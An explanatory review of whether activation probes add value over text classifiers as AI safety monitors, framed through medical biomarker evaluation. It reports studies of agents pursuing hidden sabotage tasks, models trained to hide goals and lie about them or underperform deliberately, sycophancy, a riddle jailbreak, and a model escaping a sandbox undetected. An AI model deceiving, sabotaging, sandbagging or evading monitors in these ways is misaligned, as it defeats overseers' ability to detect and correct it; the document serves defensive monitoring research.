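# When white-box safety monitors earn their cost over black-box classifiers

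## Two kinds of monitor and the question of added value

A safety monitor scores a language model's interactions for harm or misbehaviour and flags those above a threshold. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) concludes that current training methods are not robust enough to block misuse by themselves. A monitor gives the developer another chance to catch misuse.

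A black-box monitor, usually a second language model, reads only the text of the user's input, the model's output, or both. A white-box monitor reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers the model computes as it produces text. The most common white-box monitor is the probe, a small classifier, often linear, that developers train on those activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) lists probe designs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and some of these companies already use probes in production.

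A developer with a working text classifier therefore has to decide whether to add a probe, replace the classifier with one, or keep the classifier alone. Medicine has a long literature on the same kind of decision. Researchers regularly propose new biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as the level of a protein in the blood), and doctors have to ask what each one adds to the tests they already use and whether that justifies its cost.

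### How a probe works, and how text classifiers differ

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The activations that most probes use are the vector's values partway through the stack. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) probes Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers and a vector of 8,192 entries. To answer a prompt, that model computes about 655,000 of these values per token, whether or not a probe reads them.

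A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. In a toy model with three-entry vectors, the activations might be (2, −1, 0.5), the weights (1, −1, 2) and the constant −2. Multiplying each activation by its weight and summing the products gives 4, adding the constant gives 2, and the sigmoid turns 2 into a score of 0.88. Geometrically, $w$ defines a direction in activation space, and the score rises as the activation vector lies further along it.

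To find $w$ and $b$, the developer runs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts both values until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself does not change. Designers differ over which layers to use. McKenzie and colleagues chose a single layer, the 31st of 80. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector, and reports that detection got worse with fewer layers.

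The formula scores each token, but the decision to flag usually concerns a whole exchange, so the designer also needs a rule for pooling the scores. The simplest is to average over all tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that this works badly on long inputs, where a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. They did better with a running average that favours recent tokens, using its highest value as the score for the whole input. The input is flagged if its score passes a threshold.

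Black-box monitors differ in what text they read. An input classifier reads only the prompt, an output classifier reads only the response, and an exchange classifier reads the response together with its prompt. Seeing both matters when an attacker disguises the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" by uniting "sun's fire" with "sea's gift". The model's reply seems harmless on its own, but the clues in the prompt show that it describes making hydrochloric acid. In their tests, attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against an exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

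All of these text classifiers process the words with a model of their own, whereas a probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. A text classifier can therefore monitor any model, but a probe is fitted to one model's activations and must be retrained for the next. The activations at each token carry information from earlier tokens, so a probe that scores the response also has access to information from the prompt. The closest comparison is with an exchange classifier, since comparing the probe with an output classifier would make it look better than it is.

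### Measuring a monitor's errors

A monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. Medical papers call the TPR sensitivity and usually report specificity, which is one minus the FPR. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise either rate but never reduce it, so one pair of values describes the monitor at only one threshold.

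Plotting the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from high to low gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which describes the monitor at every setting. The area under the curve, called the AUC or AUROC, is 1 for a monitor that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) interprets the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen case scores above a randomly chosen non-case. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

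Halving a monitor's scores would, however, spoil its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 20% of the exchanges it scores at 0.2 are harmful. A sigmoid keeps a probe's output between 0 and 1, but this doesn't guarantee that the output is a calibrated probability. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send their probe's least certain cases to a larger model. They chose the cases nearest the median score because the probe was not calibrated well enough to use those nearest 0.5.

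One common source of poor calibration is a difference between training and deployment in prevalence, the share of traffic that is harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, while assuming that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. A probe trained on an even mix tends to overstate the probability of harm where harm is rare. Prevalence does not affect the TPR or the FPR, since each is calculated within one group, but it does affect the proportion of flags that are false. At an FPR of 1%, a million harmless exchanges produce 10,000 false flags, whether the traffic also contains ten harmful exchanges or ten thousand.

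### A marker can predict disease and still add little

The liver releases C-reactive protein into the blood during inflammation, and people with more of it have more heart disease. Kurt, Reugels and colleagues (2025), in *C-reactive protein and cardiovascular risk in the general population*, followed 448,653 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with no known arterial disease at the start. After adjustment for other risk factors, those with more than 3 milligrams of the protein per litre had a 34% higher risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death than those with less than 1.

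But a doctor who orders the test already knows the patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits, and C-reactive protein partly repeats that information. In the UK Biobank data, 14.3% of the high group smoked, against 8.1% of the low group, and the high group was also much heavier. When Kurt and colleagues looked at the protein alone, a rise from the lower to the upper quartile was associated with a 43% higher risk. This fell to 22% after they adjusted for age, sex, weight, smoking, blood pressure and a few other standard factors.

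The remainder may do little for prediction. In *Polygenic risk scores in cardiovascular risk prediction*, a 2021 cohort study, a model with the conventional risk factors reached a C-index (the counterpart of the AUC for data on when events happen) of 0.710. Adding C-reactive protein raised it by 0.004. Cook describes this as a familiar pattern in cardiology, where many promising markers are strongly associated with disease but barely change the AUC.

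Whether to test for C-reactive protein is still disputed. According to *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 review, American cardiology guidelines allow the test when the decision to treat is uncertain, while the US Preventive Services Task Force does not broadly recommend routine use. Kurt and colleagues support testing and cite a net reclassification improvement of 14.1%, a measure that counts people whose predicted risk moves in the right direction. Part of the disagreement is about which measure to use, because 14.1% sounds substantial and 0.004 sounds negligible, though both describe adding the same protein to standard risk factors.

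*Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* (Tripathy and Patel, 2026) separates three claims that studies of markers often treat as one: that a marker is associated with an outcome, that it improves prediction beyond established risk factors, and that measuring it changes treatment and improves results. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. A high AUC for a probe on its own supports only the first. To show that the probe improves detection, one must compare a baseline monitor, which is the monitor already in use or the best available without the probe, with a combined monitor, which adds the probe's signal to the baseline. The increment is the combined monitor's gain in performance over the baseline.

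The value a second monitor adds depends on the accuracy of both monitors and on how much their errors overlap. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, simulated adding a new test to one with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Even a worse test, with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, added some value when the two tests erred independently. It added less when their results were correlated among patients with the same disease status. A probe may therefore be worth adding even if it is weaker than the text classifier, while a strong probe may add nothing if it misses the same exchanges and raises the same false alarms.

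### Replacement, triage and add-on

How much a new test must achieve also depends on its role relative to existing tests. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles.

A replacement is used instead of the existing test, as magnetic resonance imaging replaced myelography, an X-ray technique for the spine. If a probe is the replacement, the text classifier is switched off. Justifying that requires a direct comparison of the two, preferably on the same exchanges with the same labels. The probe may be better because it catches more harm, or because it catches about as much for less money.

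In triage, the new test comes before the existing one and determines who needs it. Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules, a simple checklist, to avoid X-raying patients who are unlikely to have a fracture. A probe in this role scores all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the text classifier, which engineers call a cascade. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a triage test is meant to reduce the use of a more expensive or burdensome test, not to make the existing pathway more accurate. The main danger is that the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, so it never reaches the text classifier. An evaluator can therefore concentrate on the exchanges that the probe would clear but the text classifier would flag, and check how many are really harmful.

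An add-on is used after or alongside the existing test to improve decisions. For example, clinicians may reserve positron emission tomography, an expensive scan, for cancer patients in whom ordinary imaging has found no distant spread. An add-on can find more cases, possibly with more false alarms, or it can reduce false alarms. A developer can run a probe on exchanges that the text classifier has cleared, or combine the two scores for every exchange. The roles can also overlap. In the production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, the probe screens all traffic, and its score then counts towards the verdict on the exchanges it forwards.

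Cost often determines a test's role. Bossuyt and colleagues observe that the price of positron emission tomography kept it at the end of the pathway in most hospitals, while some centres had moved it to the beginning. A new medical marker usually costs more than the old test because it requires a further assay or scan, so it has to predict better to justify the cost. (Cheap triage tools like the ankle rules are exceptions.) A probe, by contrast, usually needs far less computation than a text classifier. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimated that their text classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their calculation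 assumes 46 layers with 4,096 entries each. McKenzie and colleagues list the model with 62 layers and 5,376 entries, which would bring the probe to about 667,000 operations, still some 12,000 times fewer than the classifier needs.

The measured overhead is larger than the calculated one, though still small. Alfano and colleagues ran a probe slightly more complex than a linear one on a working server and held back each piece of text until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared the model's processors, the server's output fell by up to 8%. Adding a separate processor for the probe cut the loss to 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

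The evidence a developer needs depends on how the probe is used. When a probe replaces the text classifier or triages traffic for it, the savings can justify the probe even if the whole system detects slightly less than before. An add-on probe saves nothing, because the text classifier still runs on all the traffic, so the developer has to show better detection or fewer false flags.

### An invented example: monitors A, B and C

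Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.01%. Monitor A, the baseline, is a classifier that reads only text. Monitors B and C each combine that classifier with a different probe. All the numbers are fictional.

| Monitor | Signals | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text only | 70 | 1,000 | 70% | 0.10% |
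| B | Text plus a probe | 80 | 900 | 80% | 0.09% |
| C | Text plus a different probe | 78 | 4,000 | 78% | 0.40% |

Monitor B beats Monitor A on both rates, but the two classify 718 exchanges differently. B flags 14 harmful exchanges that A missed and misses 4 that A flagged, for a net gain of ten. It also flags 300 harmless exchanges that A did not and clears 400 that A had flagged.

Monitor C catches eight more harmful exchanges than A and wrongly flags 3,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false flags the developer would accept to catch one more harmful exchange.

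## What activations can reveal that the text does not

In the invented example, Monitor B flagged 14 harmful exchanges that Monitor A missed. A better text classifier could have caught them too if the signs of harm were in the text, but no text classifier could have done so if the signs were only in the activations.

### A limit on the gain

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, derive an upper limit on what a white-box signal can add. They consider an evaluator who has watched a model answer some yes-or-no questions and now has to predict its answer to a new one:

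$$A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}{2}}$$

- $X$ is the new question, and $Y$ is the model's answer to it, coded as 0 or 1.
- $D$ is the black-box transcript, meaning the earlier questions with the model's answers.
- $V$ is any explanation of its answers that the model has given in words.
- $W$ is the output of a white-box tool.
- $A_{\text{without}}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_{\text{with}}$ is the accuracy of the best one that also has $W$.
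- $I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)$ is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, $W$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$.

The gain cannot fall below zero, because the best predictor can ignore $W$. The upper limit follows from Pinsker's inequality. Suppose that the probability of a yes is $q$ without $W$, and that $W$ changes it to $p$. The best guess is right with probability equal to the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, and the change from $q$ to $p$ can shift that figure by at most $|p-q|$. By Pinsker's inequality, $|p-q|$ is at most the square root of half the relative entropy between the two distributions. The average of that relative entropy over all values of $W$ is the conditional mutual information, and the bound still holds after averaging because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

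The limit is almost exact in some cases and loose in others. Suppose yes and no look equally likely without $W$, and knowing $W$ changes the probability of a yes to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. The best guess is then right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The mutual information is 0.020 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so the formula allows a gain of just over 10 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 10. If the probability of a yes is instead 10% without $W$, and knowing $W$ changes it to 5% or 15%, the formula allows a gain of 8.5 points, but the actual gain is zero because the best guess is always "no".

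Safety monitoring resembles the second case. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a monitor that flagged nothing would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance. The formula's condition for no gain still applies, so the best possible text reader gains nothing from $W$ if $W$ has no information about $Y$ beyond what the text provides.

### Cheaper computation and new information

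For a monitor, $Y$ is whether an exchange is harmful, $W$ is the probe's score, and the full text takes the place of $D$, $V$ and $X$. The model's weights and the text determine every activation, apart from tiny numerical differences between processors. The only other randomness is in sampling the next token, which then becomes part of the text. Anyone with the weights and the complete text could therefore recompute the activations and run the probe. So for a fixed, known model, the conditional mutual information is zero, and a text reader with unlimited compute could match any probe.

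Real text classifiers have limited computing power. To write out the hydrochloric acid recipe hidden in the previous section's riddle, the monitored model has to solve the riddle, and the solution may be readable in its activations. A small text classifier has to solve the riddle again with far less computing power, whereas a probe can use the features that the large model has already computed, with little extra computation. A large enough text classifier would find the same harm, so the developer should compare the probe with the best text classifier available for the same money or somewhat more.

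Activations can reveal more than the text when the label depends on a fact about the model that the monitor lacks. Suppose two models are identical except that one was trained to steer customers towards a sponsor's products and to deny doing so. When asked about it, both write the same denial, which is true for one and false for the other. A text reader who doesn't know which model wrote the denial can only guess. Because the models have different weights, their activations over the same words can differ, and a probe may be able to separate them. If the probe separated them perfectly, $W$ would supply 0.69 nats, all the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

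Whether a fact about the model is new to the text monitor depends on what the developer gives that monitor. A text classifier can learn about the model's habits from labelled examples of past behaviour, and each further question put to the model adds to $D$. Activations can also carry traces of text that the model processed but the monitor never received, such as a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A probe that beats a text monitor because of these traces uses information the monitor lacked, but the developer could have supplied it by giving the monitor that text.

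Monitoring activations for misuse mostly saves computation, because whether an answer helps someone make a weapon depends on the request and the answer, which a text classifier can also read. Activations could reveal more that is missing from the text when a model is deceptive, sabotages its work or has hidden goals. Researchers have focused their tests on these cases, with mixed results.

### Planted rules and false explanations

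Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* to separate what white-box tools contribute from what an evaluator could learn by asking the model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each to follow a secret decision rule. Every input listed ten fields, and the model had to answer yes or no. The rules were decision trees that used one to four of these fields. In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

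Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to state their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to confidently state a false rule based on entirely different fields. A language model then received ten inputs with a trained model's answers and, in some runs, the output of one white-box tool on the same inputs. It wrote its best guess at the rule, and another language model applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about two points.

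| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

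When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, two related tools, gradients and relevance patching, added roughly 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how much the model's preference for yes over no would shift if the representation of a field changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The other tools gave no reliable gain. They included the logit lens, which treats the activations of intermediate layers as if they came from the last layer and converts them into token probabilities, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of separate features.

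Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. For each tool, they measured how much the variation in its scores depended on which field was being scored and how much on whether the rule used that field. For relevance patching, use in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation and the field's identity for 3%. For the logit lens, identity accounted for 47% and use in the rule for 2%. The logit lens was picking up what the model was reading, which the evaluator could already see in the input, and almost nothing about how the model decided. Access to activations therefore doesn't guarantee a gain over the text, because much of what is easiest to extract from them is already in the text.

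With only three example answers, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, but its lead narrowed as the number of examples grew. More observations of the model's behaviour can therefore substitute for looking inside it. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that used neither activations nor explanations. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a majority vote among them. The program scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, where relevance patching reached 78.7%. Most of the white-box gain over the language model therefore disappears when the same transcript is analysed better. However, the program assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. Relevance patching also remained clearly better at identifying which fields mattered.

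*Pando* tests auditing tools on artificial rules in small models, and none of its tools is a probe trained on labelled harm. The evaluator received white-box output only for the ten known inputs, not for the one it had to make a prediction about, whereas a monitor reads the activations of the exchange it has to judge. Zhong and colleagues consider their setting easy because it has a single clean rule and labelled fields, and they expect audits of real models to be harder.

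### Processing the same text again

If a probe's advantage is mostly that it takes little compute, a monitor should work almost as well when the same model processes the text again in a different context. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this on four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

Oldfield and colleagues' main task concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. The model read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint about the answer the user preferred. The researchers kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The correct label therefore depends on how this particular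 model answers without the hint, but the visible text contains only the answer given with it. The models also wrote no reasoning for the monitor to read.

The monitors were more complex than linear probes. Each was an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that switched on only after the exchange had ended. Oldfield and colleagues then gave the model a yes-or-no question about its own behaviour and trained the adapter to make it answer correctly, using the stored results of the earlier computation. In a preliminary check, they either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, and trained an adapter to detect which they had done. The monitors succeeded even though the text gave no indication of the answer, so they could use information that exists only in the activations.

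The comparison monitors had the same design but worked from altered versions of the exchange. In the paraphrased version, another model had lightly reworded the input. The serialized version kept every word but packed the whole conversation into a single user message with labels for who had written what. The system-prompted version kept the words and the format and added a notice that the conversation was a replay. Oldfield and colleagues trained a separate monitor on each version to predict what had happened in the original run. They report these AUCs on the sycophancy task, averaged over five repetitions:

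| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized text | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted text | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

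The monitor with the original computation had the highest average for every model, but its lead over the strongest altered version never exceeded 0.014. It also led on a second task, in which an agent reviewed a proposed code change and the monitor had to predict whether an instruction planted in the material had changed the agent's verdict.

In the serialized version, the monitored model is trained on labelled examples and then reads the prompt and answer as plain text, which makes it close to a very good exchange classifier. It recovers nearly everything, even though the label concerns the model's hypothetical behaviour. However, it needs a complete second pass over the text, while a monitor attached to the original run only has to process the added question. Attaching the monitor to the original run therefore saves a lot of computation here but improves detection only slightly.

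The logit margin is an even simpler alternative. It is the log probability of the other possible answer minus that of the hinted one, measured when the model answers. If the model preferred the hinted answer only slightly, it would probably have answered differently without the hint. The margin needs no training and reached an AUC between 0.92 and 0.96. A developer can compute it from the output probabilities of the original run, without reading any activations. However, it depends on there being two possible answers, and Oldfield and colleagues caution that it may not extend to behaviour that unfolds over a long task.

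An average over all cases can hide a larger benefit in a few. Oldfield and colleagues isolated the cases where rewording the anecdote changed the label, which happens when the model's unprompted answer differs between the two wordings. Every monitor did worse on these unstable cases, and the logit margin's AUC was up to 0.275 lower than on stable ones. Monitors with the original computation still did better than the others on all four models, often by more than they did across all cases. One would expect the exact computation to matter here, because a monitor that reads roughly the same text cannot tell which answer a nearly undecided model gave.

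Oldfield and colleagues present their study as a response to earlier doubts. They cite 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues, in which methods with access to activations predicted no better than text-only baselines. Oldfield's team found a small, consistent advantage, which is compatible with those results because an advantage of 0.01 would be easy to miss in a less controlled comparison.

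### Sabotage by agents

The most favourable evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes although it believes them to be false. Belief in a language model is hard to define, so they count a model as believing something if its context contains clear evidence for it, if the model affirms it once nobody is pressing it to say otherwise, or if its training instilled it.

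These conditions yield two kinds of falsehood, which correspond to the distinction between saving computation and gaining new information. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result, so a reader can detect it from the transcript alone. Detecting an introspective falsehood requires further knowledge about the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same label applies to every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain falsehoods. They then asked whether probes trained on FIBS would also work on agents and on introspective falsehoods.

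For the agent tests, the researchers used two existing benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which a model works through a long task with software tools. In some runs, they also instructed the agent to pursue a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. A language model judged which steps served the side task. Every step from the first of these onwards counted as a case to detect, and all earlier steps and all honest runs counted as harmless.

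After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. The probe scored the activations over a prepared "yes" and a prepared "no", and its output was the difference between the two scores. This takes more compute than reading activations that already exist, because the model has to process the question and both answers, but much less than running a second large model over the whole transcript.

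The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, and 0.980 against 0.976 on BashArena. For one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, the difference was large at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of its sabotage steps than the text monitor did. Simple probes were less dependable. On Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot, a combination of linear probes had an AUC of 0.89, while two designs that pool information across many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

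The comparison favoured the probes in several ways. The text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this setup because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable, but a developer who can read an agent's reasoning today has a stronger baseline than the one they tested. The text monitors were also general-purpose models that scored each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100, whereas the probes were trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. The headline comparison also left out the strongest commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 and others did worse than the open models because their providers' systems blocked many of the monitoring requests, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they can detect sabotage. A developer that runs its own monitor could switch such blocking off.

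The inserted question also had to fit the situation. On BashArena, the researchers asked whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task, because vaguer questions produced false positives in long runs. Choosing a suitable question would be harder in deployment, where nobody knows in advance what form misbehaviour will take.

A language model supplied the labels by judging which task each action served, so most of the evidence of sabotage must have been in the transcripts for a reader who knew what to look for. The probe's advantage on these benchmarks is therefore best understood as cheaper detection. That could justify replacing an expensive text monitor with a probe, but the figures do not show whether adding a probe to a text monitor is worthwhile.

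### Hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases in which the words alone should not be enough to identify a lie. They used eight versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, each of which researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One fabricated citations when asked about AI safety. Asked about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, each model denied them all. The probe had to separate the false denials from the true ones, with the model's reasoning removed.

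The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two with goals related to gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. In a separate comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal in transcripts with the same structure. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and the probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995. A text monitor with no knowledge of the two models could not have told them apart, so the activations added information in this case.

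It is less clear how much the probe itself contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a measure they call the self-report logit. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and to a denial. A model may write a denial and still give an admission a higher probability than an honest model would. Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. As with the logit margin in the sycophancy tests, the information came from access to the model, but its output probabilities were enough.

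The researchers kept only the false denials that a monitor with access to the model's reasoning had flagged, and only the true denials that it had not flagged. This made the labels more trustworthy, but it also means that a text monitor that could read the reasoning had already classified every case in the test correctly. The probe therefore has an advantage only over monitors that cannot read the reasoning.

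Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. All the probes had an AUC of at least 0.98, except those on the smallest model. A text monitor with the right factual knowledge can evidently do this task too, because the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the answers and judged whether they were true. Activations add something only for a developer whose available text monitors all make the same false statements, the situation Hollinsworth and colleagues had in mind.

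The sponsor example above resembles the eighth of the hidden-goal models. Its trainers trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. When enterprise customers asked about the goal, the probe had an AUC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials at an FPR of 2%. When free users asked, it caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free tier the model in some sense does not believe it has the goal. Whether or not that is right, a probe measures the model's state at that moment, and a developer who examines a model before release may never trigger the relevant state. Similarly, the probe's AUC on the mathematics model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the context included an example of the hidden behaviour.

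Other researchers have had less success. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, *"Did You Lie?"* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight models in the new tests came from that study, so the difference probably lies in the probes, their training data or the way the researchers posed the questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), in which white-box tools did not improve the results of an automated agent that looks for hidden behaviour in models. An auditing agent has to work out what is wrong without being told, while the successful probe answered a narrow question about a goal that the researchers had already named. The evidence for using a probe is therefore stronger when a developer suspects a particular goal than when they are searching for an unknown one.

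### Whether the text is becoming less informative

All of these comparisons depend on what the text monitor can read. For agents, the most valuable text has been the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had agents attempt secret side tasks under observation. When the agent was GPT-5, access to its reasoning raised the monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors caught it very often even without the reasoning. For an agent like GPT-5, a text monitor that can't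 read the reasoning, such as those in the FIBS tests, is a weak substitute for one that can.

Whether this advantage will last is uncertain. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, did not materially reduce how well monitors could use the reasoning of the most advanced models they tested. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI were more pessimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better base models could do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what they write. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

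The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion a month later from its tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

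OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a broader set of 43 benchmarks and put GPT-5.5 at about three minutes, with the figure doubling roughly every year since 2019. The two scales are not interchangeable, but on both, models are doing more work that never appears in the text.

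AISI also tested monitors that see a model's actions but not its reasoning. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and ifeng (凤凰网) reports that AISI continues to regard monitoring as useful.

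A probe has more room to improve on text monitors when they perform worse. Reasoning that a model does not write down still takes place in its activations, but a text monitor has to redo that reasoning to follow it. METR's results are consistent with this. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, its chance of completing a side task undetected seemed to depend on how its ability compared with the monitor's, measured by the length of task each could complete. A probe reads the agent's own computation, so a gap in ability between the agent and the monitor need not limit it in the same way.

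That gives a developer a reason to test probes on each new model, but a probe improves on a weakening text monitor only if its own detection holds up. In the FIBS tests, almost every probe did better on larger models within the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families. This is encouraging, but the agents in those tests were following instructions to pursue a side task. It is harder to test whether probes would respond in the same way to misbehaviour that a model arrives at by itself, because researchers have few examples of it.

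## Incremental AUC

The usual measure of what a probe adds to a text classifier is the increment in AUC:

$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{combined}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{baseline}}$$

*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025) describes the difference in AUC with and without a new marker as the most common measure of improved discrimination in logistic regression. If a text classifier has an AUC of 0.921 and adding a probe raises it to 0.961, the increment is 0.040.

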